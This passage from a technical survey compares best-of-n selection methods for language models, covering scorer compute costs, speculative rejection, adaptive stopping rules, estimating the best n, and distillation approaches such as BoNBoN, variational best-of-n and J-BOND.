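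The strongest evidence for the charge comes from Mistral 7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, where best-of-n raised accuracy by 63.7% and the chi-squared rule by only 53.2%. Huang and colleagues found that, for one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every incorrect one. With such a scorer, pessimism has little to protect against. Since a small enough β turns the chi-squared rule into best-of-n, its smaller gain probably also means that they didn't try small enough values.

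A penalty for unfamiliarity has a different weakness, because an original answer can be as unfamiliar as a nonsensical one. The penalty might therefore favour routine replies, as MBR decoding does. School mathematics doesn't test this much, since most correct solutions resemble one another. *From Curiosity to Caution* predicts that its results will carry over to alignment tasks, but its experiments cover only reasoning questions and mainly one weak reward model.

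A team needs some responses with trusted labels to tell whether pessimism will help. It could also use those labels to choose n for plain best-of-n, either directly or with HedgeTune. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n usually matched the chi-squared rule.

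## What each method costs and what quality it buys

Choosing n well matters for cost as much as for quality, because every extra candidate is another full response to generate. Suppose a generator with eight billion parameters writes 16 responses of 500 tokens each. A language model does about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so generation, ignoring the prompt, takes

$$2\times(8\times10^{9})\times500\times16\approx1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{operations}.$$

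Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so the same rule gives the compute needed for scoring. The last column compares the total compute with that of a single response without selection.

| Scorer | Operations for scoring | Share of generation | Total, in single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on the generator's hidden states | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.003% | 16.0 |
| Embedding model (110 million parameters) and 120 similarities | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.4% | 16.2 |
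| Small reward model (400 million) | 6.4 × 10¹² | 5% | 16.8 |
| Reward model (8 billion) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 100% | 32 |
| Likelihood ratio, one extra 8B pass | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 100% | 32 |
| Likelihood ratio, two extra 8B passes | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 200% | 48 |
| Reward model (70 billion) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 875% | 156 |
| Judge (8 billion) on all 120 pairs | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1,500% | 256 |

The linear layer is the same size as SWIFT for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all the compute in the embedding method goes to producing the embeddings, since 120 similarities between lists of 768 numbers take only about 180,000 operations. A likelihood ratio needs one extra pass if the generator is one of the two models, because its probabilities are already available from generation. The judge processes 1,000 tokens per pair, and running it in both orders doubles the compute. A knockout needs only 15 matches, which take about 1.9 times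 as much compute as generation.

Replacing an 8B reward model with a scorer that uses almost no compute halves the total compute, and replacing a 70B one cuts it by about 90%. Generating the 16 responses takes the same compute whichever scorer is used, so once the scorer is small, making it smaller saves almost nothing. OASST, the 400-million-parameter reward model that beat MBR decoding in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed, would add less than 4% to the embedding method's total compute.

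### Time and memory

The same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. At two bytes per parameter, the generator's weights occupy 16 gigabytes, and the GPU must read all of them for every new token. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so generating 500 tokens takes at least 2.4 seconds. An 8B reward model scores each finished response in one pass, so its 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations could take a few tenths of a second.

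An otherwise idle GPU can generate 16 responses in little more time than one, because each read of the weights serves all 16. On a busy server, the extra candidates use capacity that could have gone to other users' requests. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-n divides a system's throughput by n even when it generates the candidates in parallel.

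The scorers rank differently again by memory use. A separate 8B reward model adds another 16 gigabytes of weights, and the embedding model adds about 0.2. A generator that judges its own candidates adds no weights, although comparing every pair takes the most operations of any method in the table.

Best-of-n also prevents streaming with any scorer, because the system can't output the first word until it has chosen a complete response. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) found this delay unworkable for a live voice service.

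### Abandoning weak candidates early

Speculative rejection reduces generation by stopping candidates that start badly. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, describe the procedure:

1. Start generating more responses than the GPU has the memory to finish.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses.
3. Discard a fixed fraction with the lowest scores and continue the others.
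4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as the memory fills again, then return the highest-scoring finished response.

The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, Sun, Haider and colleagues drew 1,000 responses and scored them after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that then scored below the eventual winner would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. In practice, the winner isn't known that early, so the method may discard the best response.

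The speculative rejection paper's claim of 16- to 32-fold efficiency applies to very large n. One H100 could finish 120 responses at a time, so plain best-of-n needed another GPU for every additional 120 candidates. With Llama 3 8B as the generator and RM-Mistral-7B as the scorer, plain best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 candidates, to match the reward that speculative rejection achieved on one GPU.

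With best-of-16, the method would discard nothing, because 16 responses of 500 tokens from Llama 3 8B need only about a gigabyte of memory beyond the weights and wouldn't fill the GPU. The claim therefore doesn't mean that best-of-16 would take a sixteenth of the compute. A fixed schedule could still reduce it. If the system halved the candidates after 125 tokens and again after 250, it would generate 4,000 tokens instead of 8,000. An 8B reward model would read about 6,000 tokens over the three rounds of scoring, so total compute would fall by about 37%.

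Some of the measured advantage also comes from software. Sun, Haider and colleagues wrote an efficient system for their own method but ran plain best-of-n with a standard library. They attribute an unexpectedly large speed-up with Mistral 7B partly to that library's inefficiency.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the selected responses with those from best-of-120. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent for runs that used ArmoRM as the scorer and discarded half of the responses in each round.

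| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

Imitating best-of-n with less compute does not easily explain the method's 20-point lead with Llama 3 8B. Requiring a good score at several stages may filter out some overrated responses, or the two generation systems may have behaved differently. In the efficiency tests, the method improved rewards less with the Instruct model, whose shorter responses leave fewer chances to discard any.

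Speculative rejection can also work without a reward model. Sun, Haider and colleagues scored responses by the generator's own average log-probability, and the method found responses about as probable as those from best-of-3840, or more probable, with a small fraction of the computation. This score favours repetitive text, so the test shows a gain in speed but not in quality. The likelihood ratio may be a better score, because its value for an unfinished response has an exact meaning. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* also describes ST-BoN, a 2025 method that keeps the candidate whose early hidden states agree most with those of the others.

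### Stopping when a response is good enough

Instead of shortening candidates, a system can generate them in small batches and stop once one is acceptable. An ordinary reward model can't tell when that is, because only the differences between its scores have a meaning. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting annotators reject all the responses they see. With J responses on offer, the model of their choices becomes

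$$P(\text{choose }y_i)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

where the 1 stands for rejection, which has a score of zero. A response with a positive score is one that annotators would more often accept than reject.

To save time, the system stops at the first batch that contains a positive score. To avoid bad responses, it uses a threshold that rises with the number of candidates N drawn so far, because a high score by chance becomes more likely with more candidates. If F is the distribution of scores on prompts that the generator handles badly, the threshold τ satisfies F(τ)ᴺ = F(0). In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 after 4 candidates to 0.75 after 32. If no candidate passes, the system can decline to answer or refer the user to a person.

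The number of unacceptable responses that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210 as plain best-of-n went from 1 to 32 candidates. Using two batches of 16 and the stricter threshold reduced that number to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The time-saving version was over 22% faster than plain best-of-n, but it used a separate setting, so the results don't show both gains at once.

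The evidence is limited to a 270-million-parameter model that wrote film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. Existing preference data also rarely records rejections. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2 labels pairs in which neither response is valid, but its developers removed those pairs before training. A judge's probability of "yes" might provide a threshold without new labels, but only if the judge rarely approves bad responses.

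#### When waiting has a price

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, from November 2026, allows at most two batches and decides on the second after seeing the first. Let u be the share of the generator's responses to this prompt that score below the best one so far. A second batch of k responses is then expected to raise u by

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-u+\frac{u^{k+1}}{k+1}.$$

For k = 8, the expected gain is 0.032 if u is 0.90 and only 0.0015 if u is 0.98. The system subtracts a penalty for each generation and each second of waiting. Suppose the penalties are 0.001 per generation and 0.004 per second. At u = 0.90, the second batch is worthwhile if it will take 5 seconds, for a total penalty of 0.028, but not if it will take 10 seconds, for a total of 0.048.

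Counting generations alone would miss this difference. The same batch can take much longer on a busy server or with a long prompt. The time the first batch takes helps predict the time for the second. The system has to estimate u from the first batch's scores, using a small model fitted to scored responses from other prompts.

The paper tested the rule in simulation on 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set. When there was no penalty for waiting, the rule matched the average score rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. Knowing u exactly would have reduced generations by 25.0%.

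When waiting time was counted along with the number of generations, the saving depended on the server. If a batch took the same time whatever its size, the rule reduced the combined total by at most 0.5% at the weights reported. If time was proportional to batch size, it reduced the total by 14.0% when a second of waiting counted as 10 generations, and by 28.2% when a second counted as 100. The rule therefore suits crowded servers better than idle ones. No one has tested it on a live system yet, and it measures quality by the rank of the proxy score, so it doesn't protect against over-optimisation.

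The rule should also work with a confidence measure, likelihood ratio or small classifier, because each gives a response a fixed score. It is harder to apply to MBR decoding, because adding a second batch changes the scores of responses in the first.

### Choosing n from samples

Neither of these stopping rules detects the n at which true quality starts to fall. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on GSM8K with the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model, the score of the selected answer kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. The paper proposes a way to estimate true quality at each n from one labelled response per prompt, whereas HedgeTune needs a label for every response it uses.

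The method starts with a log of m prompts, each with one response from the generator and an outcome o, such as a user's rating. For each prompt, it draws further unlabelled responses, scores them, and estimates the share u that rank no higher than the logged response. Best-of-n makes the logged response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so giving its outcome that weight shows what best-of-n would achieve. A rough predictor of outcomes, μ̂, makes the estimate more precise:

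$$\hat V(n)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\hat v_n(x_i)+n\,u_i^{\,n-1}\big(o_i-\hat\mu(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here v̂_n is the average predicted outcome of the winner among random sets of n samples. The second term corrects the predictor's errors using the real outcomes. This version assumes no two responses tie, and the paper also corrects for estimating u from a limited number of samples. In a synthetic test at n = 256, the predictor alone was off by 0.369, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

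The same samples can be used for every n, and the method doesn't need the generator's probabilities, so it works with models behind a paid API. But a large n puts nearly all the weight on a few responses. At n = 16, the correction from 1,000 logged responses is about as precise as one from 121 unweighted responses, by the usual formula for weighted samples. At n = 256, that falls to about 8.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n. Value Maximization picks the n with the highest estimate. For each n, Safe Improvement computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single response, adjusted for having tried several values. It picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With Qwen 3.5 4B and the OASST scorer, Safe Improvement was less likely than Value Maximization to choose an n that lowered accuracy.

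The language-model tests used only school mathematics. For chat, the outcomes would have to be human ratings, which are noisier and would require a longer log. A team also needs a new log when it changes the generator.

### Training one model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation moves the computation of best-of-n from inference to training. It uses best-of-n to train the generator, which then writes one response per prompt without a scorer. Three methods from 2024 do this in different ways.

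BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, takes the best response y_b and the worst response y_w of n samples. From the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, one can calculate how far the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model should differ between the two responses on average. The loss combines imitation of the best response with a penalty for missing that target:

$$-\alpha\log\pi(y_b\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k\right]^2.$$

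For n = 8, the target difference is about 18 nats. The loss needs only the best and worst responses, so any scorer that ranks candidates could identify them.

The other two methods try to match the whole output distribution of best-of-n. If ties are negligible, the distance from a model π to that distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(n)})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log u]-\log n.$$

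Minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-n distribution is the RLHF problem with β = 1/(n−1) and log u as the reward, where u is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below the given one. Log u is −4.6 for a response in the 1st percentile, −0.69 for the median and −0.01 for the 99th percentile, so training mainly teaches the model to avoid bad responses. The model still learns the scorer's mistakes at the top of the ranking.

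Variational best-of-n minimises this distance directly. Amini and colleagues estimate u before training by drawing M samples per prompt, so they can increase n without drawing more. In a small experiment on film reviews, M = 32 took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU and gave results competitive with larger values of M.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the KL divergences in both directions, because one alone tends to spread the output too widely and the other tends to narrow it too much. It also avoids a large n by repeatedly applying best-of-2 to the output of the previous round, so two rounds amount to best-of-4 and seven to best-of-128.

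J-BOND, the practical version from Sessa and colleagues, draws one response per prompt from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy. The model learns to imitate the better of the copy's two responses, and it gets a penalty of log 16 if its own response scores below both. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which equals −log u at u = 0.5. This takes only two comparisons per prompt, so a judge could replace the reward model, though they didn't try one.

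J-BOND achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths, and Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. It doesn't require choosing n in advance, but selection keeps getting stronger during training, so a team with an imperfect reward model still has to decide when to stop.

#### What the imitation loses

Amini and colleagues compared best-of-n with models trained to imitate it on summarising Reddit posts. They used n = 100, a 2.8-billion-parameter generator and a larger reward model as the judge. Best-of-n had the highest win rates, and variational best-of-n came closest. BoNBoN was competitive at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but fell well behind at 0.75 and 1. The BoNBoN paper itself reports high win rates with little effect on other features of the text.

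Zhu and colleagues distilled best-of-n for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Their scorer predicted how users would behave, including whether they would return, rather than which response they preferred. In simulated conversations, training on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses raised predicted retention as much as reinforcement learning, which needed about 17 times as many GPU-hours. A live test confirmed that more users returned, but users can return without preferring the responses or benefiting from them.

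The distilled models didn't copy the selector faithfully. Selection made users agree with the chatbot more often, but in the distilled models agreement either fell or stayed the same. With one loss, IPO, the responses degenerated into a repeated filler token while predicted retention stayed high. BoNBoN uses a similar squared loss, though its imitation term may prevent this.

#### When distillation pays

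By a rough estimate, training on 10,000 prompts would save as much computation as it used after about 13,000 answers. For each prompt, generating 16 candidates and scoring them with an 8B reward model takes 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Learning from the best and worst candidates adds about 0.6 × 10¹⁴, since a training step takes roughly three times as many operations as reading the text. Each later answer then saves about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Failed runs and repeated training could multiply the number of answers needed several times, but a busy service would still reach it quickly.

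Distillation also makes a large scorer practical, because the scorer runs only during training. After about 110,000 answers, distilling with a 70B reward model takes less total compute than best-of-16, even if the best-of-16 scorer takes none. For a team with many users, distillation may be the better way to avoid running a large reward model for every answer.

Best-of-n remains preferable when traffic is low, the generator's weights are inaccessible, or preferences change often. Ichihara et al. and Jinnai et al. point out that when preferences change, a tuned language model must be retrained, while best-of-n needs only a new reward model.

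### The scorers side by side

The table gives scoring compute as a share of generation compute in the same 16-candidate example. People judged the responses only for the first row, and the other results rely on reward models, language models or existing reference scores. An asterisk marks a possible combination that none of the cited papers tested.

| Scorer | Preference data and model access | Scoring cost | Best evidence on human preference | Regularisers |
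|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward model | Human comparisons; text of the responses | 100% (8B) to 875% (70B) | Win rate with human judges rose, then fell as n grew (Dubois and colleagues) | Similarity and length penalties, soft best-of-n, chi-squared rule; random pick from the top* |
| Small reward model | Human comparisons; text | 5% | OASST beat random choice and MBR decoding on all three test-bed prompt sets | Similarity and length penalties, soft best-of-n; random pick from the top* |
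| Similarity to the other candidates | None; text | 1.4% | Beat random choice by 4 to 18 points in the test bed; changed AlpacaEval win rates by −1.4 to +1.5 points (Wu and colleagues) | Length penalty*, soft best-of-n* |
| Confidence | None; token probabilities | Near zero | Slightly worse than a random sample on health questions (Giannone and colleagues) | Similarity penalty*, soft best-of-n*, random pick from the top* |
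| Likelihood ratio | Comparisons already used to tune a model; probabilities from the tuned and untuned models | 100% to 200% (8B models) | Best-of-4 raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 36.6% (Zhou and colleagues) | Similarity and length penalties*, soft best-of-n*, random pick from the top* |
| Linear layer on hidden states | Labels, so far only for correctness; hidden states | 0.003% | None (Guo and colleagues tested correctness) | Similarity penalty*, soft best-of-n*, unfamiliarity penalty* |
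| Judge, one response at a time | No new comparisons; text | 100% (8B) | Achieved 21% of the possible improvement with GPT-5 and 69% with GPT-5.2, on different sets of prompts (Landesberg) | Similarity and length penalties*, soft best-of-n*, random pick from the top* |
| Judge, all pairs | None for a prompted judge, comparisons for a trained one; text | 1,500% (8B) | A trained preference model won 68% of comparisons, against 64% for a reward model (Hosseini and colleagues) | Similarity penalty on Borda scores*, random pick from the top* |
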